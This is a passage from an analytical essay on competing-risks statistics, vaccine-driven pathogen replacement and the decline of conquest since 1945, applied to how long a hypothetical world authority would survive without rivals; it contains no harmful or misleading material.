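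Assuming a constant hazard raises the lower end of the range. In an example that Lindqvist adapts from earlier work, two causes have constant observed hazards, and the first would also have a constant hazard if it acted alone. That hazard must then lie between its observed value and the sum of the two. For the illustrative institution this means between 0.3% and 1% a year, or a risk of 26% to 63% over a century. The hazard can't start below 0.3%, because at the beginning rivals have not yet conquered anyone and the observed internal failures are a minimum for the whole population. If it is constant, it can't fall below 0.3% later either. Independence gives exactly 0.3%, so if the hazard is constant, the simple deletion in the previous section gave the most optimistic answer that fits the record.

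However, all of these bounds assume that removing an institution's rivals does not change the date at which it would fail from internal causes. A state that would have had a fatal coup in its eightieth year among rivals has it in the same year without them. Under this assumption, removing conquest cannot shorten an institution's life, so the upper bound is the 63.2% risk it already faced.

Hazard substitution changes the dates at which institutions would fail from internal causes. If the army became so dangerous without a foreign enemy that the internal hazard rose to 1.5%, 78% of institutions would fail within a century, well above Peterson's upper bound. If rivals had been funding most of the rebellions, and their disappearance cut the internal hazard to 0.1%, only 9.5% would fail, which is below the lower bound. The bounds cover uncertainty about what would have happened to the conquered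 states if they had not been conquered, but not any change in how generals, governors and rebels behave once rivals are gone.

### Looking for other illnesses in the dead

One way to learn about the people a disease killed first is to check what other conditions they had. In *Gains in life expectancy after elimination of major causes of death*, Mackenbach, Kunst and colleagues (1999) searched 5,975 Dutch death certificates from 1990 for conditions that could have killed the patient if the recorded cause had not. A condition counted only if it was long-lasting, was not a complication of the recorded cause, and could itself become fatal or lead to a fatal disease. Pneumonia in a lung cancer patient, for example, did not count, because eliminating the cancer would also eliminate the pneumonia.

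*Competing Causes of Death* (Mackenbach, Kunst and colleagues, 1997), a companion study of the same certificates, counted about 46 such conditions per 100 deaths. After adjusting for age and sex, people who died of cancer had roughly half as many as the average, and people who died of respiratory disease had 42% more. Someone saved from cancer is therefore likely to be healthier than someone saved from respiratory disease.

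The team then recalculated how many years of life expectancy the Dutch would gain if each group of diseases disappeared, using cancer as the reference.

| Disease removed | Men, usual calculation | Men, adjusted | Women, usual calculation | Women, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer (reference) | 3.83 years | 3.83 | 3.38 years | 3.38 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 4.93 | 4.02 | 4.52 | 3.37 |
| Respiratory disease | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
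| Other diseases | 2.51 | 1.91 | 2.76 | 1.92 |

In the usual calculation, the benefit of removing cardiovascular disease was about 30% greater than that of removing cancer. After the adjustment, it was 5% greater for men and no greater for women. The figures for respiratory disease halved.

These corrections are only relative, because Mackenbach and colleagues had no comparable data on the living and could not say how much the cancer figure itself was too high. They also had to assume that a condition found twice as often among one group of the dead would kill survivors from that group at twice the rate (strictly, they used odds ratios). Doctors also fill in death certificates unevenly, partly because the official guidelines discourage them from listing unrelated illnesses.

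Historians could examine conquered states in a similar way, noting for each whether its treasury was empty, its succession disputed or its provinces already in revolt. If the conquered states had many more such problems than states that survived the same period, the 25.9% would be too low. The work would be laborious, and historians might look harder for weaknesses in states that lost. Even a perfect survey would show only how troubled the conquered states already were, not whether the end of conquest causes such problems in healthy states.

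### Copulas and two meanings of removal

Actuaries often assume a particular strength of dependence between causes of death. They usually model it with a copula, a formula that joins separate survival curves into one joint distribution. After choosing the copula and the strength, they solve for the separate curves that would reproduce the observed deaths. Kendall's tau is a common measure of strength. It is 1 if people with later potential dates of death from one cause always have later dates from the other, −1 if they always have earlier ones, and 0 if the causes are independent.

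In the running example, moderate positive dependence raises the risk of failure in a century without conquest from 26% to 37%, using a formula called the Frank copula with a tau of 0.35. With a tau of −0.35, the risk is about 20%. Another common formula, the Clayton copula, gives 35% at a tau of 0.35. All these models fit the original deaths perfectly, so the record provides no basis for choosing between them.

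Dimitrova, Haberman and Kaishev (2013), in *Dependent competing risks*, found that the answer also depends on how one defines removing a cause. They used deaths among women in England and Wales in 2007, when life expectancy at birth was 81.66 years. To "ignore" cancer, they dropped each woman's potential date of cancer death and kept her other dates. To "eliminate" it, they calculated the survival of women whose potential date of cancer death was pushed to the limit of human life, set at 120 years. The two definitions agree only if the causes are independent. The table gives the change in life expectancy, in years.

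| Kendall's tau | Cancer ignored (Gaussian copula) | Cancer eliminated (Gaussian copula) | Cancer eliminated (Frank copula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.35 | +4.7 | −74.3 | −6.3 |
| 0 | +3.6 | +3.6 | +3.6 |
| 0.35 | +2.4 | +25.8 | +10.6 |
| 0.91 | +0.4 | +38.3 | +19.4 |

Stronger positive dependence reduced the gain when Dimitrova and colleagues ignored cancer, because the women who escaped cancer were close to dying of something else, but it greatly increased the gain when they eliminated cancer. Under elimination, the choice of copula mattered almost as much as the strength of the dependence.

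They recommend elimination, partly because it is more intuitive. If two diseases share a cause, such as obesity, treating that cause will reduce both. They also argue that only positive dependence needs to be considered, since removing a disease usually improves survival.

Neither argument carries over well to a world authority. Eliminating conquest, in this sense, means studying the states that would never have been conquered anyway, and under positive dependence those are the robust ones. A world authority escapes conquest only because it has no rivals, and that doesn't make it less prone to a disputed succession or an empty treasury. The results for individual diseases suggest the same problem. In a version of the model with four causes of death, removing respiratory disease adds 0.9 years if one ignores it and 10.3 if one eliminates it. Eliminating cancer or heart disease adds a similar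 10.6 or 12.0 years. Much of the gain from eliminating a disease seems to arise because the calculation then describes hardier women.

Ignoring the risk from rivals is closer to the case of a world authority, but it assumes that each institution's date of internal failure would stay the same, which rules out hazard substitution by assumption. Restricting the model to positive dependence would not help either, because the dispute is about whether removing a rival improves survival.

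### Partial assumptions about cancer and heart disease

Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2006), in *Supplement to "Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer"*, set out to measure progress against cancer without assuming that cancer and heart disease were independent. They used US death rates for each year of age from 45 to 80 in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000. They first tried Peterson's bounds, but these were too wide to show whether survival from cancer had improved or worsened.

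They then added one assumption, that between the two years everyone's potential time until cancer death had been multiplied by one common factor and everyone's potential time until cardiovascular death by another. The two times could be related in any way. For each pair of factors, a computer searched for a joint distribution of the two times that would reproduce the deaths in both years. The pairs for which one existed formed the range of possible answers.

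In the draft version, Honoré and Lleras-Muney estimated, assuming the risks were independent, that the time until cancer death had lengthened between 1970 and 2000 by about 6% for white men and 9% for white women. Without that assumption, the estimates rose to about 10% and 20%. The larger estimates fit their suspicion that success against heart disease had masked progress against cancer.

The method was much less informative about complete removal. In 2000, a white man aged 45 had a 75.6% chance of living past 75. Honoré and Lleras-Muney calculated that eliminating cardiovascular disease could have left this chance unchanged or raised it to as high as 91.9%. The tight estimates for cancer also depended on the assumption of common factors. When the researchers kept that assumption for cancer but dropped it for heart disease, the change in white men's time until cancer death could have been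 anything from a 35% reduction to more than a doubling.

A similar trade-off appears whenever analysts use measured characteristics to get around Tsiatis's theorem. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) sets out conditions under which such characteristics can be used to recover the separate risks. But according to the cancer study's draft, the effects of these characteristics must vary continuously and without limit, whereas a death certificate records categories such as sex and marital status. For states, the ideal would be a measure of exposure to invasion that ranged down to zero. Remote islands come close to zero exposure, but they probably differ from continental empires in many other ways.

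### Politicians who retire to avoid defeat

Political careers show how one risk can cause another. A member of the US Congress can leave by losing an election or by retiring, and a member who expects to lose may retire first. The departure is then recorded as voluntary, even though the prospect of defeat caused it.

Political scientists have tried to build this dependence into their models. *Non-Independence in Competing Risk Models* describes a method, proposed by Sanford Gordon in 2002, that builds on the older idea of random effects. These are unmeasured terms, drawn from an assumed distribution, that raise or lower hazards and can link one risk to another. Such a model can estimate the correlation between risks, but the estimate depends partly on the assumed shape of the distribution. Tsiatis's theorem still applies, so a differently shaped model with independent risks would fit the deaths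 or departures equally well.

In *Systematically Dependent Competing Risks and Strategic Retirement*, Fukumoto (2009) modelled the dependence more directly, by letting the risk of leaving for one reason depend on the risk of leaving for another. In simulations, a standard model underestimated strategic retirement, and the new model reduced the bias. When Fukumoto reanalysed data on congressional careers, representatives appeared to retire strategically, and electoral pressure removed more of them than earlier researchers had recognised.

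Removing one risk can lower another. Some members of Congress retire to avoid defeat, so if Congress abolished elections, many would stop retiring. Similarly, a government may fall apart because an invasion is coming, and historians may record the collapse as a mutiny or a palace coup. Deleting only the 0.7 points of conquest would leave such cases among the 0.3 points of internal failure.

### Cases in which a threat really disappeared

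Measuring hazard substitution requires cases where a threat disappeared and the institutions that had faced it continued. These cases can be used to estimate the substitution fraction, which is the rise in the other hazards divided by the hazard removed. If the hazard of conquest falls from 0.7% to zero and the internal hazard rises from 0.3% to 0.5%, the fraction is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The fraction is 1 if the other hazards have risen by as much as the removed hazard fell, and negative if they have fallen too, as retirements would in a Congress without elections.

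Comparing internal hazards before and after rivals disappear can mislead, because those hazards also change for unrelated reasons, such as economic crises or the spread of cheap weapons. A comparison group helps separate these effects from the effect of losing rivals. Suppose that over the same years the internal hazard of states that still had dangerous neighbours rose from 0.3% to 0.4%. Half of the rise in the states that lost their rivals would then probably have happened anyway, and the fraction would be 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14. This method works only if internal hazards in the two groups would otherwise have changed by similar amounts, which is doubtful if the states that lost their rivals were already the strongest.

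Researchers can easily avoid the exposure effect by counting internal failures per year at risk instead of their total number. Selection is harder to deal with, but it leaves a recognisable pattern. In the example of robust and fragile states, the average internal hazard without conquest never rises above its starting level of 0.3%. It falls to 0.26% after a century, more slowly than it would have with conquest. If researchers follow a fixed group of states and the internal hazard jumps soon after the threat disappears, selection among states with constant hazards can't explain the jump. The group has to exclude newly founded states, since a wave of fragile newcomers would also raise the average.

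The small number of deaths also makes a real rise hard to detect. Fifty states followed for 75 years provide 3,750 state-years at risk, in which we would expect about 11 internal failures at an annual hazard of 0.3% and 19 at 0.5%. A two-thirds rise in the hazard would therefore add only about eight failures, and the hazard in the comparison group is also uncertain. Medicine has far larger samples, from populations in which vaccines or treatment removed a disease. For states, the closest parallel is the decline of conquest since 1945, which also allowed many weak states to survive inside fixed borders.

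## Learning from diseases that were removed

When Bernoulli removed smallpox from his calculation, he left every other cause of death unchanged. Vaccines have since eliminated or suppressed several infections in real populations, so epidemiologists can check whether the other causes of death stayed the same. In some cases they increased, which is called hazard substitution, and in some they hardly changed. After measles vaccination, deaths from other infections may even have fallen.

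### Strains that replace each other

The pneumococcus is a bacterium that lives harmlessly in the noses and throats of many young children. Occasionally it gets into the blood or the fluid around the brain and causes invasive disease, which can kill. It has more than 100 strains, which differ in the sugar capsule around the cell. Vaccines cover only the strains that most often cause invasive disease. PCV7 covers seven strains, and its successor, PCV13, adds six more.

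The vaccines also stop children from carrying the targeted strains, so other strains spread into the space left in the nose. *Quantifying the mechanisms of vaccine-induced serotype replacement in Streptococcus pneumoniae* (Assad, La and colleagues, 2026) uses national French surveillance from 2002 to 2023, a period that spans both vaccines. Children were about as likely to carry pneumococci at the end of the period as at the beginning, but invasive disease among them fell from 4.8 to 2.86 cases per 100,000 a year, presumably because the replacement strains cause disease less often.

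The substitution fraction is at most 0.6, because the vaccines cannot have prevented more than the original 4.8 cases and other strains cannot have added more than the 2.86 that remained. If the targeted strains originally caused 80% of the disease and then vanished, the fraction is about 0.5. Both figures assume that disease rates would otherwise have stayed constant.

Older adults in England fared worse. They caught fewer of the targeted strains once children stopped passing them on, but by 2016/17 their total rate of invasive disease had returned to its level before PCV13, according to Nikhab, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the potential impact of the 20-valent (PCV20) and an adult 21-valent...*. Other strains had added about as many cases as the vaccine had prevented, a substitution fraction of roughly 1. In 2023/24 the PCV13 strains caused only 29% of the English cases whose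 strain was known. In the United States, however, disease from strains outside the vaccine stayed stable, according to a commentary quoted in SPS's *Invasive pneumococcal disease incidence in children and adults in France*, so removing some strains does not always lead to more disease from others.

*Pneumococcal Meningitis in a Region of Northern Spain, 1993–2023* gives separate rates of one form of invasive disease for each group of strains, which allows a direct calculation.

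| Strains causing meningitis, cases per 100,000 a year | Before vaccination | After PCV7 | After PCV13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven in PCV7 | 1.04 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| The six added in PCV13 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.15 |

After PCV7, the targeted strains fell by 0.82 and the six others rose by 0.54, while the strains in neither vaccine stayed level. This gives a substitution fraction of 0.66. The figure is rough because the region had only about 60 cases in those years, and the statistical uncertainty in the rise alone gives a range of about 0.15 to 1.7.

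With a fraction of 0.66, the illustrative institution's internal hazard would rise from 0.3% to 0.76% a year when conquest disappeared. Its risk of failing within a century would be 53%, much closer to the 63% it faced among rivals than to the 26% expected under simple deletion.

Assad and colleagues also sequenced the bacteria's genomes to find out where the replacements came from. New families of bacteria could have taken over, or the old families could have persisted while members with vaccine-targeted capsules gave way to members with other capsules. The team modelled what each process would have produced alone, then found the mixture of the two that best matched the real trends in carriage. Changes within the old families made up 82% of that mixture, so most of the replacement came from relatives of the strains that the vaccines had removed.

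### A defence that ended with the disease

Smallpox vaccine also protects against monkeypox, now called mpox, a related virus that people can catch from animals. Health authorities stopped vaccinating once smallpox was gone. Hutin, Williams and colleagues (2001) explain in *Outbreak of human monkeypox, Democratic Republic of Congo, 1996 to 1997* that vaccination in the country had stopped by 1983, and that the share of people susceptible to monkeypox then grew.

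Monkeypox was 20 times as common there in 2005–2007 as in 1981–1986, according to *Emergence of Monkeypox as the Most Important Orthopoxvirus Infection in Humans*. By 2010 only about a quarter of the population had a smallpox vaccination scar. The review lists the lapse in vaccination as one of four explanations, and several may have operated together. Better reporting probably does not explain all of the increase. *The changing epidemiology of human monkeypox* found an increase in Nigeria too, from 3 cases in the 1970s to 181 in 2017–2019.

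The twentyfold increase in monkeypox started from a very low level. If monkeypox had originally caused a thousandth as much illness as smallpox, the increase would give a substitution fraction of only about 0.02. An institution whose internal hazard is already 30% of the total has a break-even multiplier of only 3.3, so a twentyfold rise would leave it far worse off than if it had kept its rivals.

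### When other causes barely move

Human papillomavirus (HPV) also comes in many types, a few of which cause most cervical cancer. Vaccination against types 16 and 18 raised the same worry that other types would replace them. Removing one type helps others spread only if it had been suppressing them. *Measuring effectiveness of the cervical cancer vaccine in an Australian setting* considered replacement unlikely, because the evidence suggested that HPV types interact only slightly, if at all.

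Later data mostly fit this prediction. The review *Population-Level Effects of Human Papillomavirus Vaccination Programs on Infections with Nonvaccine Genotypes* found increases in five types that the vaccines don't target, but the increases were not consistent across the two age groups or across vaccines. Type 31 became less common among girls and women under 19, probably because the vaccines give some protection against types closely related to the ones they target.

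*Update on Effects of the Prophylactic HPV Vaccines on HPV Type Prevalence* takes the opposite view, citing a study of women in northern Italy. Between 2005 and 2019, high-risk types that the vaccines don't cover more than doubled in cervical smears, while the high-risk types that the newest vaccine covers changed little. It is hard to see how other types could have replaced types that had not declined, so something else may have caused at least part of the increase.

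*Haemophilus influenzae* type b, or Hib, was a major cause of childhood meningitis until vaccination nearly eliminated it. The UK government bulletin *Laboratory reports of Haemophilus influenzae by age group and serotype, England* puts Hib at 0.034 cases per 100,000 people in 2025. A related strain, type a, has been rising since 2018 but had reached only 0.044 per 100,000, or about one case per 2.3 million people. Even if every type a case occurred because Hib had declined, type a would have replaced very few of the Hib cases that vaccination eliminated. These figures do not rule out replacement by other forms of the bacterium.

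### Measles and the infections that follow it

Measles can damage a child's immunity to other diseases, an effect called immune amnesia. *Biphasic pattern in the effect of severe measles infection* describes how the virus depletes the immune system's memory cells and reduces existing antibodies against other infections. Removing measles could therefore prevent deaths that doctors attribute to other diseases, which would make the substitution fraction negative.

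In *Long-term measles-induced immunomodulation increases overall childhood infectious disease mortality* (2015), Michael Mina and colleagues compared deaths from other childhood infections in three rich countries before and after measles vaccination. They found that measles was associated with higher mortality from these infections for two to three years afterward, and concluded that it might have contributed to as many as half of all childhood deaths from infectious disease before the vaccine.

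The Danish evidence is thin. Bendel and Matthes (2026), in *Why historical data matter for understanding the long-term effects of measles*, point out that Denmark had 19 deaths from other childhood infections in 1986, the year before it introduced the vaccine, and 16 in 1991. The difference could easily be chance. Taken alone, these numbers are another example of little change, and they come from a time when infections already killed very few Danish children.

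Bendel and Matthes also argue that children typically caught measles at a later age than that at which most deaths from other infections occurred. In early twentieth-century Copenhagen, the average age at measles infection was about five and a half, but deaths from other infections were concentrated in the first years of life. In 1911, excluding infant diarrhoea, 280 of the 568 such deaths among people under 20 occurred before the age of two. Only 48 occurred between five and nine, when immune amnesia from a typical case would have had its effect. The objection is strong against the claim of "half", but it does not exclude a smaller effect. Many children could have caught measles well before the average age, and 31 of that year's 40 measles deaths were of children under two.

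The evidence that measles leaves children prone to illness is stronger than the evidence that it later kills them. *Association of Previous Measles Infection With Markers of Acute Infectious Disease* surveyed 2,350 young children in the Democratic Republic of Congo and found that the odds of a recent fever were 1.8 times as high among those whose mothers said the child had had measles. But some of those children may already have been sicklier or poorer before they caught it. Jackson and Black (2017), in *Available studies fail to provide strong evidence of increased risk*, reviewed studies of diarrhoea deaths 4 to 26 weeks after measles and found no strong evidence of an increase.

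Even a fall in deaths from other causes after vaccination would not prove immune amnesia. Some researchers believe that live vaccines strengthen the immune system in general, which would produce the same pattern. Bendel and Matthes note that this theory is not widely accepted, and propose testing immune amnesia on records from before the vaccine existed.

### Why safety from one danger raises the value of avoiding others

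Removing a cause of death can also change how carefully people guard against the remaining ones. Economists usually expect people to become more careless, like the smokers in Vaupel and Yashin's example. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999) argued in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* that people take more care instead.

In their model, Tᵢ is the age at which cause i would kill, and the length of life is the earliest of these ages:

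T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Suppose someone knows they would die of one disease at 60 and of another at 70. Money spent on postponing the later death is wasted, so they spend it on postponing the earlier one until the two dates coincide. Now suppose a public programme postpones the first disease to 80 at no cost to them. The second disease then limits their life, so it becomes worth paying to postpone it. The programme therefore also reduces deaths from the second disease, which it did not target.

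*The Production of Child Health in Kenya* (Mwabu, 2008) describes a study by Dow and colleagues of tetanus vaccination among pregnant women in Malawi, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The vaccine protects newborns from tetanus but has no direct effect on their weight. Dow and colleagues nevertheless found that vaccination had a strong positive effect on birth weight. They reasoned that a mother whose baby is safer from tetanus has more incentive to invest in care during pregnancy.

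Mwabu found a similar association in Kenya. A referee objected that the positive estimate was inconsistent with Mwabu's model, in which the vaccine had no direct effect on birth weight. Mwabu replied that the estimate captured the extra care that vaccination induced, and that it would shrink to zero if the data recorded all of that care. The answer is coherent, but Mwabu lacked the data to test it. Women who get vaccinated may be those who would attend clinics and look after their health anyway, which would produce much the same association.

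*A Theory of Health Investment under Competing Mortality Risks* (Chang, 2002) showed that the argument for equalising the dates fails when people do not know when each cause would strike. With constant, independent hazards λᵢ, life expectancy is 1/(λ₁ + λ₂ + …), so reducing any hazard, even a small one, increases life expectancy. Safety from one cause still makes protection against the others more valuable, but the size of the effect depends on how far ahead the decision-maker looks. The table shows what the illustrative institution would gain by cutting its internal hazard from 0.3% to 0.2%.

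| What the decision-maker values | Gain while rivals exist | Gain without rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Survival for 10 years | 0.9 percentage points | 1.0 percentage points |
| Survival for 100 years | 3.9 percentage points | 7.8 percentage points |
| Average lifespan | 11 years | 167 years |

Once conquest is impossible, a founder who wants the institution to last for centuries has far more reason to invest in internal stability, but the change barely affects the incentives of a ruler who expects to leave office within a decade.

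Protection also costs money that people could spend on living well. Chang found that the spillover occurs only if the protections reinforce each other strongly enough to outweigh this cost and other effects. Otherwise, cheaper protection against one cause can lead people to buy less protection against another. A government could likewise respond to the end of conquest by spending less on internal stability.

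### What the conditions would look like in an institution

These cases suggest some conditions that decide what happens to the remaining hazards.

| Condition | Medical example | What would count in an institution | Effect on the internal hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The removed cause was using up something that other causes need | Room in the nose for pneumococci | Troops, weapons or ambitious officers once busy with a foreign enemy become available for internal struggles | Rises |
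| A defence lapses when its main target disappears | Smallpox vaccination and monkeypox | The government closes an intelligence service that also caught domestic plotters | Rises |
| The removed cause weakened its survivors | Measles and immune amnesia | Wars that the state survived left debts, armed veterans or a damaged administration | Falls |

If a removed cause meets none of these conditions, as seems roughly true of HPV, the other hazards should stay about the same, though the kind of incentives Dow and colleagues describe could still lower them.

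One army can meet the first two conditions at once. If it stays at full strength after the last enemy has gone, its generals have the means for a coup and less to occupy them. If the government disbands it, there may be nobody to put down a revolt. An analyst would therefore need to know how large the army was and what it was doing about internal threats before the enemy disappeared.

If wars weaken states, the historical record should show a higher internal hazard in the years after a war than in years of peace. Suppose that the illustrative institution fights a war every 30 years, and that its internal hazard is four times as high as usual for the three years after each war. An average internal hazard of 0.3% then implies about 0.23% in normal years. Removing the wars would lower the hazard to that level, giving a substitution fraction of −0.1. Wars would have to do more severe or longer-lasting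 damage for their removal to make much difference. A comparison of states after wars would also have to allow for the fact that unstable states might get into more wars, just as sickly children may be more likely to catch measles.

The analogy with disease has limits. Replacement strains spread through millions of children, and those best suited to the vacant niche multiply. A singleton is the only institution of its kind, so new forms of coup or revolt cannot evolve in others and spread to it. But plotters can think ahead and copy methods from history, so they may find an opening faster than bacteria would.

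A vaccine also leaves the child otherwise much the same, whereas an authority that has just absorbed its last rival is larger and more diverse than before, and may have inherited the defeated army. These changes could raise its internal hazard even if it met none of the conditions in the table.

In medicine, people outside the patient can also respond when one disease replaces another. When six other strains spread after PCV7 was introduced, researchers identified them and manufacturers added them to PCV13, and the rate of meningitis from those strains in northern Spain fell from 0.79 to 0.15. A singleton would have to notice and treat a new internal threat itself, possibly relying on the same officials who were causing it.

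## The decline of conquest since 1945 as a test

Conquest is the closest equivalent among states to a disease that vaccines have eliminated. It has ended very few states since 1945, so the period since then might show whether other dangers grow when conquest becomes rare. Several political scientists think other dangers did grow, because secure borders left many states weaker and more prone to civil war.

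### Counting state deaths

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal made the first systematic study of how often states die. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. This covers annexation and some occupations, so the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq count as violent deaths even though neither country disappeared. A coup does not count, because the country's own government still controls its foreign policy.

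Fazal's 2004 article used the Correlates of War list, a standard dataset of states that had at least 500,000 people and diplomatic recognition. Study notes on the article list 50 deaths among 202 states between 1816 and 1992, 35 of them violent. The 2022 essay says one state disappeared every three years from 1816 to 1945, or about 43 in all, which is consistent with that total. But it also says that about a quarter of all states died violently in those years, whereas 35 out of 202 is only 17%. The figures probably differ because Fazal revised the list of states for a 2007 book. A list that depends on recognition can easily miss victims of colonial conquest. For example, Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there.

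According to the study notes, 70% of the deaths were violent, the same as conquest's share in the running example. The other 30% in Fazal's data are mergers and dissolutions. These do not correspond to internal failure, because a state that joins a federation has not failed in the sense used here. The data also exclude coups and revolutions. They therefore measure the hazard of conquest much better than the internal hazard.

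Fazal says there were about a third as many states before 1945 as there are now, or roughly 65. One state death every three years therefore implies a total hazard of about 0.5% a year, which is lower than the 0.7% in the running example. If 70% of those deaths were violent, conquest contributed about 0.36 percentage points.

Fazal compared state deaths before and after 1945 using a Cox model, the method that Sandberg applied to dictators. According to the study notes, a state's hazard of violent death after 1945 was about 6% of its earlier level, after allowing for power, alliances and location. The fall was therefore about 0.34 points a year. It remained when Fazal excluded state deaths from the Second World War, so a cluster of conquests around 1940 does not explain it. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, had about 2.4 times the hazard of other states, while a state's power made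 little difference.

### What replaced annexation

Powerful states kept interfering in weaker ones after 1945, but usually without changing their borders. When the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, it installed a friendlier government and claimed no territory. Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia in 1978, except that it claimed some disputed islands. Fazal attributes the change mainly to a norm against territorial conquest, which the United States helped write into the UN Charter, and adds that nuclear weapons and growing trade made conquest less attractive.

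Some of this interference made internal conflict worse. Fazal cites the sociologist Ann Hironaka, who argues that opportunistic leaders intervened in other countries' civil wars to prolong them, as South Africa did in Angola in the 1980s. An analyst who blamed all the civil wars since 1945 on the loss of external threats would overlook the part played by rivals who were still active, which a world authority would not have.

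Conquest also continued on a smaller scale. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) found that attempts to take whole states became less common, but attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier researchers had recognised. Before 1945, an attacker often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then, attackers have more often used a fait accompli, seizing a small area quickly and trying to avoid a war over it. They increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison.

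The political scientist Dan Altman has since extended the data to 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), an announcement of the book *Taking Territory*, the motives often include domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) describes Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an outlier because Russia tried to capture an entire sovereign country.

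Small seizures barely affect the hazard of state death, since a country that loses an uninhabited island still exists. They matter more for the theory that fear of losing land makes rulers build strong states. If governments still had reason to fear such losses, the pressure on them fell by less than the 94% drop in violent state deaths suggests. Altman also sees the change in conquest as a result of war's decline, not its cause. If so, some effects that other scholars attribute to secure borders may come from the general decline of war. The distinction matters little for a singleton, which would face neither annexation nor war with another state.

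### How territorial threats could build states

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that war made the modern European state. The political scientist Boaz Atzili starts from this claim in *Good Fences, Bad Neighbors* (2012), where he blames fixed borders for much of today's state weakness. Van Evera, Kacowicz and colleagues (2012) debated the book with Atzili in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 5*. One reviewer, Hendrik Spruyt, explains there how war made states in Europe.

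Feudal armies usually numbered several thousand men, who owed their lord about forty days of service a year. At the end of the Hundred Years' War, France had a standing army of around 14,000. By the late sixteenth century, the Spanish Empire and its enemies could field armies ten times that size. Rulers built up administrations to collect the taxes that paid for these armies. Stronger neighbours conquered and absorbed many of the states that failed to keep up.

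Jeffrey Herbst, who studies African politics, argued that the process did not work the same way in Africa, where new states inherited their borders rather than having to fight for them. Atzili extended the argument to other regions. *Border fixity*, Atzili's 2006 doctoral thesis, defines border fixity as a norm that forbids foreign conquest and annexation of another state's homeland territory. Once rulers can rely on this norm, they can avoid the expense of controlling their whole territory and winning the loyalty of its people. The state stays weak or becomes weaker, armed groups take over areas it does not control, and civil war follows. Fazal gives the example of Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, who could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to defend the borders.

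An army and tax system built to resist invaders can also help a government put down rebels. Both may decay once the fear of invasion has gone, leaving the government more exposed to rebellion. This would be hazard substitution of the kind that followed the end of smallpox vaccination, which had also protected people against monkeypox.

The evidence for the European part of the argument is still disputed. *War Did Make States*, by Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, finds that war helped early modern states expand their territory. But a state can expand without becoming safer from its own generals or provinces, so territorial growth is only indirect evidence about the internal hazard.

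### Atzili's six cases

Atzili defined a state's strength as its ability to monopolise legitimate force, rule effectively and keep its society reasonably united. He compared taxation, the bureaucracy, the reach of schools and courts, and public spending far from the capital. He studied four main cases and two additional ones, Poland-Lithuania and Israel, that did not fit the expected pattern.

| State | Period | Territorial threat | Result |
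|---|---|---|---|
| Brandenburg-Prussia | 1640–1740 | High | A minor German state became strong and efficient |
| Argentina | 1810–1880 | Moderate | The state grew stronger, but taxation and services outside the centre stayed weak |
| Poland-Lithuania | 1648–1795 | High | The king could not centralise power, and neighbours partitioned the country |
| Israel, including the years before statehood | 1920–1967 | High, despite the norm | A strong state |
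| Lebanon | 1950–2006 | Low, because foreign armies did not annex land | A weak state with civil war |
| Congo | 1960–2006 | Low, for the same reason | A weak state with civil war |

The comparison between Brandenburg-Prussia and Congo fits the theory well, but Poland shows how dangerous the supposed remedy can be. Its leaders faced severe threats and still failed to build a strong state, partly because outside powers deliberately supported nobles who vetoed reforms. Rivals weakened Poland internally and then conquered it. If that happened often, the substitution fraction would be negative.

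Arie Kacowicz, another reviewer, doubted that fixed borders were a major cause of weakness. Kacowicz thought the cases had more to do with the relationship between a state and its society than with borders. Argentina became stronger after 1880, but not necessarily because of territorial wars, apart from a campaign against its own indigenous population. Kacowicz also argued that if fighting spills easily across the borders of Lebanon and Congo, those borders are porous and the norm may be irrelevant.

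Atzili had a good answer to the last point. Foreign troops repeatedly entered both countries but did not annex land or change the official borders. Atzili's theory is that only the threat of losing territory for good pushes rulers to build a state, so an invasion without that threat should have little effect.

The other objection is harder to answer. Atzili compared how two of Rwanda's neighbours handled refugees after the 1994 genocide. In Zaire, armed Hutu groups used the camps as bases for attacks on Rwanda, which contributed to two invasions and a war that cost millions of lives. Tanzania's army and police kept the camps mostly free of weapons and stopped cross-border raids. But the norm protected the borders of both countries, so the comparison shows that a stronger state can contain this kind of danger, as Kacowicz would expect, but not that the norm made Zaire weak.

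Spruyt thought that Atzili's argument was largely right but that others had already made most of it. He also complained that the cases matched the theory too neatly. In Lebanon and Congo, domestic factions welcomed foreign powers as allies against one another. Spruyt asked why outside pressure unites some societies and splits others. The question matters for a world authority because the loss of rivals would remove a source of unity in the first kind of society and of division in the second.

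Spruyt suggested testing more states from the period after 1945, when they all faced similar conditions, such as superpower rivalry. Atzili replied that nearly every state then enjoyed the same protection from conquest, with Israel and perhaps Taiwan among the few exceptions. This leaves almost no comparison group. The norm against conquest also grew gradually. Many states recognised the borders Israel gained in 1948, but for decades no other country recognised its conquests of 1967. Researchers therefore cannot look for a sudden jump in the internal hazard at a single date to help rule out selection.

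Cameron Thies, also a reviewer, pointed out that individual leaders affected the outcome in every case, from David Ben-Gurion in Israel to Mobutu in Congo. With only six states, it is hard to separate the effect of borders from the effect of their leaders.

### More weak states or weaker states

In the reply to the reviewers, Atzili writes that without fixed borders, "states would have likely been less weak and fewer weak states would have survived". The first claim, that the norm made states weaker, describes hazard substitution. The second, that it kept weak states alive, describes a selection effect. Atzili finds it hard to imagine Congo surviving in a world that permitted conquest. If a neighbour had absorbed it, one very fragile state would have disappeared from the average without any other state becoming safer.

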